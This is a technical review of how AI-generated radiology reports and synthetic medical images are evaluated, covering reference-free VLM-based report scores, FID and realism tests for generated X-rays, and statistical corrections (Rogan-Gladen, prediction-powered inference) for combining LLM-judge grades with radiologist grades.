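RadRef comes close to GREEN without a reference, but it gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs. If each tie counts as half right, its agreement falls to 0.618 × 73.1% + 0.382 × 50%, or 64.3%. That is 8.3 percentage points behind CRIMSON on the same measure, although with only 50 X-rays the difference could be chance. However, ReXVal's radiologists counted errors against the reference report, which gives an advantage to scores that use the same reference.

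The second test used the X-rays as the standard. Two radiologists looked for false findings and omissions in 200 reports on 100 X-rays. Each X-ray had its original report, written by a radiologist, and one generated by MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad. When RadRef ranked the two reports on each X-ray by omissions, its Kendall's tau with the two radiologists' average was 0.295 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.47). The tau between the two radiologists was 0.386 (0.20 to 0.55). This comparison has to exclude GREEN and CRIMSON because one of the two reports is their reference.

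RadRef's agreement with the readers therefore comes fairly close to the readers' agreement with each other, which was low. The comparison also slightly favors RadRef, because it was scored against the average of two readers, which is less noisy than the single reader each radiologist was scored against.

The results were weaker when Schwartz and colleagues ranked the 100 generated reports against each other. For omissions, RadRef agreed with one reader on 64.1% of pairs and with the other on 53.0%, about the same as the scores that use a reference. For false findings, it agreed on 50.1% and 51.9%, no better than chance and far below CRIMSON's 76%. RadRef-FF, a separate count of assertions that the VLM confidently contradicts, did a little better, at 53.4% and 61.7%. When a reference exists, CRIMSON is the better way to detect false findings.

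### Changing the image, the report or the indication

A reference-free metric could perform well by favoring reports that look typical, without using the image. Schwartz and colleagues tested RadRef for this by scoring ReXVal's reports against other patients' X-rays. RadRef's agreement with radiologists on the correct pairings was 4.1 standard deviations above the average for 20 random pairings. Reassigning the reports instead gave a gap of 3.6 standard deviations, so RadRef uses both the image and the report.

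The evidence that the indication (the reason for the examination) helps is weaker. In 498 other studies, RadRef preferred the radiologist's report to MAIRA-2's in 66.5% of cases. With another patient's indication, the figure was 2.7 points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference was −0.7 to 6.0, which includes zero. The indication changes some rankings, but this test does not show that the right indication improves them. The 66.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because simply choosing the report that asserts more findings would pick the radiologist's in 56.8% of cases. When the alternative was LLaVA-Rad's report, that rule picked the radiologist's in 62.2% of cases and RadRef did so in 64.1%.

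Another control replaced the generated report with an empty one. On 150 X-rays, the empty report scored higher than MAIRA-2's in 1.0% of cases with BLEU-4, 10.7% with GREEN, 30.7% with RadRef, 54.7% with CRIMSON and 90.7% with BERTScore, counting ties as half. A high percentage may be correct, because a draft full of false findings can be worse than no draft. Radiologists would have to judge which of MAIRA-2's drafts were worse than an empty report to find the right percentage. *RadMatch* made a similar comparison with a template that lists only normal findings. No model beat the template on abdominal CT, and 38 of 41 sets of CT reports had significantly more errors than the template.

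More worryingly, in a set of 500 X-rays, RadRef scored 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports below zero, and so below an empty report, compared with 19.6% of LLaVA-Rad's. Nobody has independently checked these cases against the images. However, switching between two VLMs, MedGemma-27B and Lingshu-32B, changed the share of reports below zero by 15.4 percentage points, while changing the model that parses the report changed it by at most 1.8 points. Much of the problem is therefore probably in how the VLM interprets the X-rays.

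The choice of VLM also affects agreement on ReXVal. Agreement was 73.1% with MedGemma-27B, 68.6% with Lingshu-32B and 60.0% with RadVLM-7B. With MedGemma-4B, a smaller version of the first model, it was 43.3%, which is no better than chance. The metric therefore needs to be tested again whenever the VLM is replaced.

### Whether the VLM looks at the image

A VLM can answer a question about an X-ray from the wording alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions and then swapped the X-rays. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" every time it gave an answer. Three other VLMs used the image, but when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, they still repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored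 86% and 82%, while the models scored between 50% and 73%.

Some questions asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray, which is what a VLM judge has to decide. On these, the two best VLMs had about the same balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) as a language model that received no image.

Showing the VLM the whole report may make this worse. *Modalens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-27B, RadRef's main VLM, by replacing X-rays, usually with another of the same patient. The model changed its answer in 4.26% of trials when the prompt included the original report, and in 20.94% when it didn't. According to labels taken from the reports, the correct answer changed in about 21% of trials, so 4.26% looks much too low. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the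 same weakness in models that judge other kinds of images. These models tend to reward plausible text even when it contradicts the image.

RadRef avoids this problem because its VLM never receives the report. Its opposed questions also help with a second problem that Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found. In one version of their test without the report, MedGemma answered "yes" to five of the 14 questions almost regardless of the image. If it also answers "yes" to the opposite question, RadRef's belief is near 1/2 and the finding hardly counts. This prevents a confident mistake, but it also means that omitting the finding barely lowers a report's score.

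### The circularity objection

RadRef replaces the radiologist's interpretation of the X-ray with a VLM's, and the VLM may miss the same findings as the model that wrote the report. If both overlook a nodule, the belief that it is present is low, and the report isn't penalized for omitting it. A better model that reports the nodule loses points, just as it would if a reference report had omitted the nodule.

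Models from different developers can share mistakes. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays and measured how often their errors coincided, using the phi coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The coefficient averaged 0.46 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.82 across pairs of models. As a group, the models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones, including 71% of pneumothoraces.

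A phi of 0.46 would weaken a judge considerably. If the generator and the judge each got 20% of findings wrong, and their errors were independent, the judge would also be wrong about 20% of the generator's errors. With a phi of 0.46, both are wrong in 0.2² + 0.46 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 11.4% of cases, so the judge shares 57% of the generator's errors. The true phi for single findings may be lower. Wang and Li counted whole answers as right or wrong, and almost every answer to one type of question contained an error, which makes the models look more alike. They also took most of their labels from radiologists' reports, and a wrong label makes several correct models appear to err together.

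A second objection is that a VLM good enough to judge reports could write them instead. One reply is that checking a single finding is easier than writing a report, as checking the solution to an equation is easier than finding it. In Wang and Li's results, GPT-5.1 made an error in 86.9% of its open descriptions but in only 29.8% of its answers to questions about one finding. This seems to support the reply, but a long description has many chances to go wrong, and the right answer to 79% of the questions was "yes". Gemini 3 Flash kept its error rate on the questions to 20.8% mostly by defaulting to "yes", and its balanced accuracy was 52.7%, close to guessing. GPT-5.1's balanced accuracy was 74.2%, so some models can check findings moderately well.

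*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the reply more directly and found evidence against it. Six VLMs answered questions about medical images and then checked the answers. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. Checking an answer about an image often means solving the same visual problem again. Hiding the original answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it.

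Narrower checks worked better. Jin and colleagues had a model turn the disagreement between two answers into a specific visual question, then answer that question without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the correct ones. RadRef's questions about single findings are fairly narrow, but they do not focus on the detail that separates a true finding from one that looks similar.

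A better reply to the second objection is that a judge doesn't have to be more accurate than the generator, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a VLM misses 30% of effusions and its misses are independent of the generator's, it would notice 70% of the effusions the generator overlooked. An evaluator can measure how much their mistakes overlap by running both models on patients with a same-day CT and counting how often they miss the same abnormality. Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible start but doesn't guarantee independence. MedGemma, MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad come from different teams, yet Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that models in their study may have been trained on MIMIC-CXR, the source of all their test cases.

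### Other ways to check a report against the image

Some developers train a specialised checker instead of questioning a general VLM. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) made 27 million false findings by reversing, moving or replacing the findings in real reports. Their model learned to tell these from real findings and to mark each finding's location on the X-ray. It classified at least 90% of findings correctly on four data sets. Because it uses location, it might catch the error in report B, which RadRef cannot catch. But it checks only what a report states, so it does not detect omissions.

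Mahmood and colleagues also report a concordance of 0.997 between their checker's error scores and scores based on the true findings, using averages for seven report-writing models on four data sets. This suggests that the checker can estimate a model's overall quality, but it could still make many mistakes on individual reports. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) gives a more modest result for single sentences. On reports from a model not used in its training, its verifier would rank a correct sentence above an incorrect one about 75% of the time.

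A checker can also use an ordinary image classifier. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) trained a small language model to flag disagreements between a report and a classifier's scores for nine findings. The model correctly judged 98.5% of the report-score pairs, compared with 80.5% for a keyword-based program. These figures measure how well the checker compares the text with the scores, so if the classifier misses an effusion, the checker can be counted as correct when it approves a report that omits it.

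All these methods need a rule for findings that one side does not mention. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, had a VLM fill in a checklist from an X-ray, then had eight other models use the checklist to verify sentences from reports. Of the sentences that correctly ruled out a finding the checklist did not mention, one model accepted 1.0% and another accepted 97.0%. RadRef avoids this ambiguity with an explicit rule that an unmentioned finding scores 0. When Schwartz and colleagues removed the separate category for unmentioned findings, RadRef's preference for radiologists' reports over MAIRA-2's fell from 66.5% to 48.6%.

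Developers have also started to train models on such scores. *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025) rewards a model when a separate medical model scores its report as similar to the X-ray. The trained model may then learn to make errors that the scoring model doesn't detect.

Good results at one hospital may not carry over to another. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared more than 345,000 predictions from three VLMs with labels from three institutions. They conclude that each site has to measure this agreement for itself, and again if the format of the questions changes. Before using a reference-free metric, a hospital should therefore have radiologists label a sample of its own X-rays and compare the VLM's predictions with those labels for each finding. If the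 VLM does little better than chance on a finding, the metric can't be used to judge whether a draft reports that finding correctly.

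## Judging generated medical images

Researchers also use AI to generate medical images, for example to train other models when real scans are scarce. Only some of these tasks have a correct image to compare the generated one with.

In reconstruction, a model turns incomplete or noisy data into a clear scan. An evaluator can degrade a good scan, have the model restore it, and compare the result with the original pixel by pixel. In translation, a model turns one type of scan into another, such as an MRI into a CT. A reference for this comparison exists only if the same patient had both scans and the two line up. An X-ray generated from the prompt "moderate right pleural effusion" has no such reference, because many different X-rays would be correct.

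Comparing pixels can mislead even when a reference image is available. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is meant to be higher for better images. For an image with grey levels from 0 to 255, it is 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error). If a model erases a nodule of 10 by 10 pixels from a 512 by 512 image, changing each of those pixels by 50 levels, the mean squared error is 100 × 50² / 512² = 0.95 and the PSNR is 48. If the model instead keeps the nodule but brightens the whole image by 5 levels, the error is 25 and the PSNR is only 34, so the image missing the nodule scores higher. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, but *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) cites clinical examples in which both measures missed local errors.

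### Comparing sets of images with FID

For images made from prompts, evaluators usually compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network called InceptionV3, trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs, turns each image into about 2,000 numbers, or features. FID measures the distance between the two sets' features, on the assumption that each set follows a normal distribution. With a single feature, the formula would be

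FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the feature's mean in each set and σ its standard deviation. If the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones have 12 and 2, FID is (−2)² + 1² = 5. Lower is better. The full version also accounts for how the features vary together.

FID does not measure whether each image matches its prompt. Suppose 50 prompts specify an effusion on the right and 50 specify one on the left, and the model draws every effusion on the wrong side. The set still contains 50 of each, so its FID can be as good as if every image were correct.

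Real models show a similar mismatch. *CheXGenBench* (Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models that generate chest X-rays from text, using a version of FID with features from a network trained on X-rays. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a better FID than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (91 against 119), but its images matched their prompts much less well (0.04 against 0.33 on a score that compares the embeddings of image and prompt).

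FID also depends on the number of images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, split 320 real X-rays into random halves and found an average FID of 43 between them. One set of 320 generated X-rays had an FID of 53. The gap would probably be wider at equal sample sizes, because each real half had only 160 images and larger samples usually lower FID. When the researchers divided the same generated images by disease into four groups of 80, the FIDs rose to between 85 and 100.

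One of Dutt and colleagues' main findings is that models generate poor images of rare diseases. Their best model, Sana, had an FID of 45 for X-rays without abnormalities and 199 for a group of less common pleural abnormalities. Sana was trained on fewer examples of the rare group, but part of the gap may reflect the smaller sample used to calculate that group's FID.

A single distance also cannot distinguish poor images from a lack of variety. Nishankar and colleagues therefore measure coverage separately, as the share of real images with a generated image close by. In their test on brain MRI, one model's images were individually plausible but covered only 38% of the real ones.

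### Which features suit medical images

InceptionV3 was trained on everyday photographs, so it may not capture details that matter in a scan. The evidence is mixed on whether a network trained on medical images works better.

Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, trained 16 image generators on X-rays, CT and MRI. Five specialists tried to tell the generated images from real ones and rated their realism. The researchers then calculated the Fréchet distance between the generated and real images, using features from 11 networks. Distances from networks trained on photographs mostly ranked the generators as the specialists did, but those from networks trained on RadImageNet, a large collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images, did not. On liver CT, the RadImageNet distances ranked the specialists' favorite generator among the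 worst. However, the evidence for the photograph-trained networks is fairly weak. The most promising one had a correlation of 0.475 with the realism ratings and a p-value of 0.064, above the paper's threshold of 0.05.

Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, found problems with both kinds of network. Three experienced readers rated 90 synthetic mammograms in six groups. FID tended to be worse for the groups the readers found more realistic, and the RadImageNet version agreed with the readers even less, though this comparison rests on only six groups.

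When the same researchers tested translation from MRI to CT of the lower spine, the RadImageNet version did better than FID. FID favoured a model called MUNIT, whose images had visibly lost bone structure, while the RadImageNet version's score reflected the loss. When a program outlined the bones in MUNIT's images, its outlines had an overlap of only 0.10 with the correct ones, the lowest of six models. The highest was 0.28, compared with 0.95 on real CTs, so even the best of the six models could be useless in practice.

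Konz and colleagues propose replacing learned features with 464 predefined measurements of brightness and texture. Across their image-translation tests, the resulting distance had an average correlation of −0.43 with performance on tasks such as outlining organs, compared with −0.17 for FID. A stronger negative correlation is better, but −0.43 is still too weak for the distance to replace testing the task itself.

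Nishankar and colleagues also used RadImageNet, but trained their network on the images without disease labels. Its features separated real brain MRIs from generated ones with an area under the curve of 0.82 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.56 for InceptionV3. The training method may therefore matter as much as the training images. But separating real from generated images is a different task from ranking generators as experts would, so an evaluator should still check the chosen features against expert ratings of similar images.

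### Real-or-synthetic tests

Evaluators often ask radiologists to tell generated images from real ones. Wang and colleagues did this with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They wrote prompts from the reports on 320 X-rays showing an enlarged heart, pneumothorax, pleural effusion or pneumonia. For each prompt, each model generated one image from the text alone and another from the text plus a normal X-ray of a patient of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists judged the 1,280 synthetic and 320 real images one at a time.

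| Model and input | Synthetic images spotted | FID |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2, text only | 48.7% | 118 |
| gpt-image-2, text and normal X-ray | 30.2% | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, text only | 63.5% | 144 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, text and normal X-ray | 37.8% | 105 |

Overall, the radiologists spotted 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real ones. FID ranked the four sets in the same order as the radiologists did, so it tracked realism here. The researchers then showed each radiologist the image-conditioned fakes they had missed, each next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out 79% of gpt-image-2's images and 84% of Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%.

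RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The fakes came from GPT-4o and RoentGen, a model specialised in chest X-rays. When the radiologists did not know the study's purpose, only 41% noticed that some of GPT-4o's images were AI-generated. Once they knew, their average accuracy in distinguishing real from synthetic X-rays was 75% for GPT-4o's dataset and 70% for RoentGen's, a difference that could be due to chance, according to the abstract by Tordjman (2026). Typical signs of a fake were overly smooth bones, very symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures.

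These results do not show that the synthetic images were clinically correct. Wang and colleagues told the radiologists which finding each image was supposed to show and asked only whether the image was real. They acknowledge that they did not check the diagnosis or its severity. A model could do very well on this test by returning the normal X-ray unchanged, because the image would look real even though it showed no disease. The images from gpt-image-2 resembled the normal X-rays more closely than Gemini's (SSIM of 0.68 against 0.61). This could mean that gpt-image-2 preserved the anatomy better, or that it added less disease.

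A radiologist can recognise a generated image as fake by its smooth ribs even when it shows the pneumothorax exactly as requested, so evaluators should ask about realism and content separately. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated brain images for realism, quality and how healthy the brain appeared. One method often got high ratings for realism, while another did well on health.

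### Checking for the requested finding

The most direct check is to have radiologists interpret the image without seeing the prompt, then compare their findings with the prompt. The study of GPT-4o's fake X-rays came close to this. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, which suggests that the intended findings were usually recognisable.

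A classifier can check many more images than a radiologist can. *Pixels Under Pressure* (2025) generated 5,000 chest X-rays for each disease and measured how many a classifier assigned to the correct disease. But a classifier trained only to name diseases cannot detect whether an effusion is on the requested side, and it may accept a crude imitation that a radiologist would reject.

### Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones

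If the images are meant for training other models, the evaluator can test that use directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, call this the gold standard, because biomedical images are often generated mainly to enrich training data. They also describe cases in retinal imaging where FID disagreed with such tests.

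In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers entirely on images from Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image model, and tested them on images from real patients. The table gives the area under the curve, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.

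| Test | Trained on synthetic images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, first X-ray collection | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia, second X-ray collection | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Kidney stones on CT | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Detached retina, public photographs | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Detached retina, private photographs | 0.663 | 0.628 |

This is a strong result for a model not built for medicine. The X-ray and CT differences were not statistically significant, but that does not make the two kinds of training equivalent. For kidney stones, the 95% confidence interval for the synthetic-trained classifier ran from 0.60 to 0.82, so it could be much worse than the other classifier. When Peng and colleagues left in Nano Banana's watermarks and overly wide borders, the 0.792 fell to 0.643. In several tasks, the synthetic-trained classifiers overestimated patients' risk, which the area under the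 curve does not measure.

Synthetic images that help with one task may not help with another. When Dutt and colleagues added 20,000 synthetic X-rays to the 20,000 real ones used to train a disease classifier, its average area under the curve rose from 0.73 to 0.76, whether the images came from Sana (FID 54) or Stable Diffusion 1.4 (FID 125). For a program that outlines collarbones, adding Stable Diffusion 1.4 images lowered the overlap with the reference outlines from 0.67 to 0.59, while Sana images made almost no difference. For a report-writing model, Sana images raised the GREEN score from 0.27 to 0.32, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 images left it unchanged. Dutt and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only the broad shapes, which even poor generators get right, while the other two tasks depend on fine texture.

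A use-based test can also miss flaws. *Metrics that matter* (2025) reports that standard image metrics largely missed subtle changes to signs of disease, and that performance on the use-based test showed only a limited drop. X-rays with an impossible number of ribs may still be good enough to train a classifier, but they are unsuitable for teaching medical students.

### Copied training images

A model can pass all of these tests by copying its training images. The copies look real because they are nearly identical to real images, and they have an excellent FID. But they add nothing new to a training set and may expose a patient's data.

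Dutt and colleagues tested for this with 2,000 captions from the training data. Each model generated ten images per caption, and a network estimated the probability that each image showed the same patient as the original X-ray. They kept the highest of the ten scores and classed the X-ray as high risk if that score exceeded 0.85. Depending on the model, 196 to 498 of the 2,000 X-rays were high risk. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the most high-risk cases despite its poor FID. X-rays with disease carried more risk than healthy ones.

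They also note that the models' average scores, up to 0.57, come close to the 0.59 for real pairs of X-rays from the same patient. This comparison may exaggerate the danger, because the highest of ten scores is naturally higher than a single score. A fairer baseline would be the highest of ten scores for real X-rays of different patients, some of whom have similar chests.

### VLMs as judges of images

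A VLM could in principle check realism, anatomy and the requested finding at once. In *MedGEN-Bench*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had the medical VLM Lingshu-32B grade outputs from 1 to 5 and compared its grades with those of three clinicians on 1,000 cases. Weighted kappa was 0.60 for the overall grade and 0.48 for the accuracy of the clinical findings. The overall grades differed by almost a point on average. The cases included written answers as well as images, so agreement on images alone could be higher or lower.

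The researchers also replaced the input image to test whether the judge's grades would change. Without a reference, the judge's grade for consistency between image and text fell by 2.16 points with a blank image, but by only 0.57 with another image of the same type. The judge could therefore miss an output that suits a different patient, and VLMs have the same weakness when they judge reports.

VLMs vary widely at spotting fake images. On the GPT-4o dataset, GPT-4o itself was 85% accurate and GPT-5 83%, but Llama 4 Maverick reached only 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. Text that accompanies an image can also change a VLM's verdict. *Text Over Image* (2026) tested this by adding information about where the image came from. Telling the models to ignore it hardly helped, and accuracy was as low as 1.8% on cases where the text had shifted the verdict. An evaluator should therefore remove file names,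 source labels and the generating model's name before showing a VLM the image. Checking for the requested finding requires the prompt, so it is safer to ask the VLM what the image shows before revealing the prompt.

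## Estimating quality from many machine grades and few human ones

An LLM judge can grade many thousands of reports but makes systematic errors, while radiologists can carefully grade a few hundred. An evaluator can have the judge grade every report and radiologists grade a random subset without seeing the judge's grades. Comparing the two sets of grades on that subset lets the evaluator estimate the judge's errors and correct the overall quality estimate.

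### Correcting a pass-fail judge

Suppose the judge passes 60% of a system's reports. On the subset, it passes 90% of the reports that radiologists accept and 30% of those they reject. If radiologists would accept a share θ of all the reports, the judge should pass 0.90θ + 0.30(1 − θ) of them. Setting this equal to 0.60 gives

θ = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

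If the judge passes 66% of a second system's reports, and its error rates are the same, the corrected rate is (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 60%. The second system is 10 percentage points better than the first, although the judge's uncorrected pass rates differ by only 6. The judge multiplies every real difference by 0.60, the gap between its pass rates for good and bad reports. This gap, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

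This judge's raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. If 95% of a system's reports were acceptable, its raw pass rate would be 87%.

### How the two error rates widen the interval

The 90% and 30% are themselves estimates. Let a and b stand for these two pass rates, p for the judge's overall pass rate on n reports, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of accepted and rejected reports in the subset. The variance that Lee and colleagues give is then

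[p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b)².

Suppose radiologists accept 100 of the 200 reports in the subset, and the judge alone grades another 1,000. The variance is (0.00024 + 0.000225 + 0.000525) / 0.36 = 0.00275, so the standard error is 5.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Treating the error rates as exact would narrow the interval to 45% to 55%. The interval around the raw rate, 57% to 63%, is the narrowest but does not contain the true value.

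Adding more machine grades would barely narrow the interval. Even with a million, it would be 50% ± 8.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the subset the radiologists graded. Their 200 grades alone give 50% ± 6.9 points, so in this example the evaluator would get a narrower interval by ignoring the judge than by applying the standard correction.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human grades alone. If the true rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, the judge has to be right about 85% of the time on each. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

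### Prediction-powered inference

The standard correction uses the radiologists' grades only to measure the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses them as direct evidence of quality. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give its formula for a mean:

estimate = judge's mean on the reports only it graded + mean of (human grade − judge's grade) on the subset.

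For example, suppose a judge gives 1,000 reports an average of 4.2 out of 5. On five other reports, it gives 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4, while a radiologist gives 4, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The radiologist's grades minus the judge's are 0, −1, 0, −2 and 0, with a mean of −0.6, so the estimated average radiologist grade for the 1,000 reports is 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6. Five reports are far too few in practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human grades for each system, and Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15.

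In the pass-fail example, the judge passes 90 + 30 = 120 of the 200 reports in the subset, and radiologists accept 100. The mean difference is −10 percentage points, so the estimate is again 60% − 10% = 50%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human grades and adjusts them:

estimate = human mean on the subset + λ × (judge's mean on the other reports − judge's mean on the subset).

If the judge passes a larger share of the other reports than of the subset, the subset was probably harder than average, and the estimate rises. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's grades correlate with the radiologists'. It is close to 0 for a useless judge, which leaves the human mean almost unchanged, and about 0.52 in the example.

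| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 60% | ± 3.0 points |
| Standard correction | 50% | ± 10.3 points |
| Radiologists' 200 grades alone | 50% | ± 6.9 points |
| PPI | 50% | ± 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ± 5.7 points |

Arawjo expresses the gain as an effective number of human grades, m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)), where m is the size of the subset, N is the total number of reports and ρ is the correlation between the judge and the radiologists. Here ρ² is 0.375, so the effective number is 200 / (1 − 0.375 × 1,000/1,200), or about 291. The judge's 1,000 additional grades therefore improve the estimate as much as about 91 more grades from radiologists would. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with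 software for planning the sample size.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the standard correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes as the subset. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with the standard correction. But the 41 to 49 human votes in each subset would give an interval of roughly 23 to 26 points on their own, so the judges, which were weak, seem to have added nothing.

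The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with radiologists. In one of Arawjo's simulations with pass-fail grades, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to a false finding about 37% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Another example used synthetic data in which a judge favoured long texts and a new prompt made texts shorter and better. The judge agreed closely with the human grades (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), but its raw scores showed no difference between the prompts. After correction with 15 human grades per prompt, the new prompt scored 1.43 points higher out of 25, close to the true difference of 1.5.

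### When the judge's error rates differ between systems

The 10-point gap in the first example assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both systems. Suppose it favours the second system's style, as self-preference would imply, and passes 42% of that system's unacceptable reports instead of 30%. The second system's corrected rate is then (0.66 − 0.42) / (0.90 − 0.42) = 50%, and it has no lead. An evaluator could easily miss the difference between 42% and 30%, because with 100 rejected reports from each system its 95% interval is −1 to 25 points.

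Measuring the error rates once and using them for every system saves work and gives narrow intervals, but it relies on the risky assumption that all systems share the same rates. In the example, shared rates give a gap of 10 ± 7 points, while rates measured separately on 200 reports per system give 10 ± 14. PPI++ gives 10 ± 8 with the same separate subsets and doesn't need that assumption.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly shared rates can fail. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology exam questions, but raw grades from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction divided this gap by 0.38, which put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate subsets put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which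 is the right direction but too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with its confidence interval. If J is low or clearly differs between systems, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for a method that gives a more favourable result. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify assuming shared rates, as the example with 100 rejected reports shows.

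### When the subset is not random

Evaluators may want radiologists to grade more of the reports that the judge failed. Suppose the radiologists grade 120 reports that the judge passed and 120 that it failed, and accept 90 of the first group and 15 of the second. The judge therefore passed 90 of the 105 accepted reports (86%) and 30 of the 135 rejected reports (22%). The standard correction then gives (0.60 − 0.22) / (0.86 − 0.22), or about 59%, although the true rate is still 50%.

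Reweighting corrects this, as it does for an enriched sample of cases: 0.60 × 90/120 + 0.40 × 15/120 = 50%. But it works only if the evaluator knows how the sample was drawn. If radiologists skip reports that look difficult, the evaluator doesn't know the right weights. Song and colleagues found that every method they tested, including the analysis that used only human labels, was biased when the chance of having a human label depended on the unknown outcome.

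Reusing an old subset can also bias PPI if its cases were harder than the new ones. Suppose radiologists accepted only 30% of the old reports and the judge passed 48%. PPI would apply that difference of −18 points to the new 60% pass rate and estimate 42%. The standard correction would still give 50%, because all it takes from the subset is the judge's pass rates on good and bad reports. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But harder cases may also change those pass rates, so a new random subset is safer.

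The evaluator must also keep the subset separate from any reports used to improve the judge. Arawjo counts even small prompt changes made after looking at disagreements as a breach, because they make the judge seem more accurate on the subset than it is elsewhere. Most versions of PPI also assume that earlier grades do not influence which cases people grade next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

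### Errors too rare for the subset

Suppose a system puts a finding on the wrong side in 1 of every 200 reports. A random sample of 200 reports has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of containing at least one such error, and a sample of 30 has only a 14% chance. For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs 598 reports (ln(0.05) / ln(0.995), rounded up).

Finding no errors of a given type in a sample of reports is weak evidence of safety. If n reports contain none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 reports, that is 1.5%, or about one error in 67 reports.

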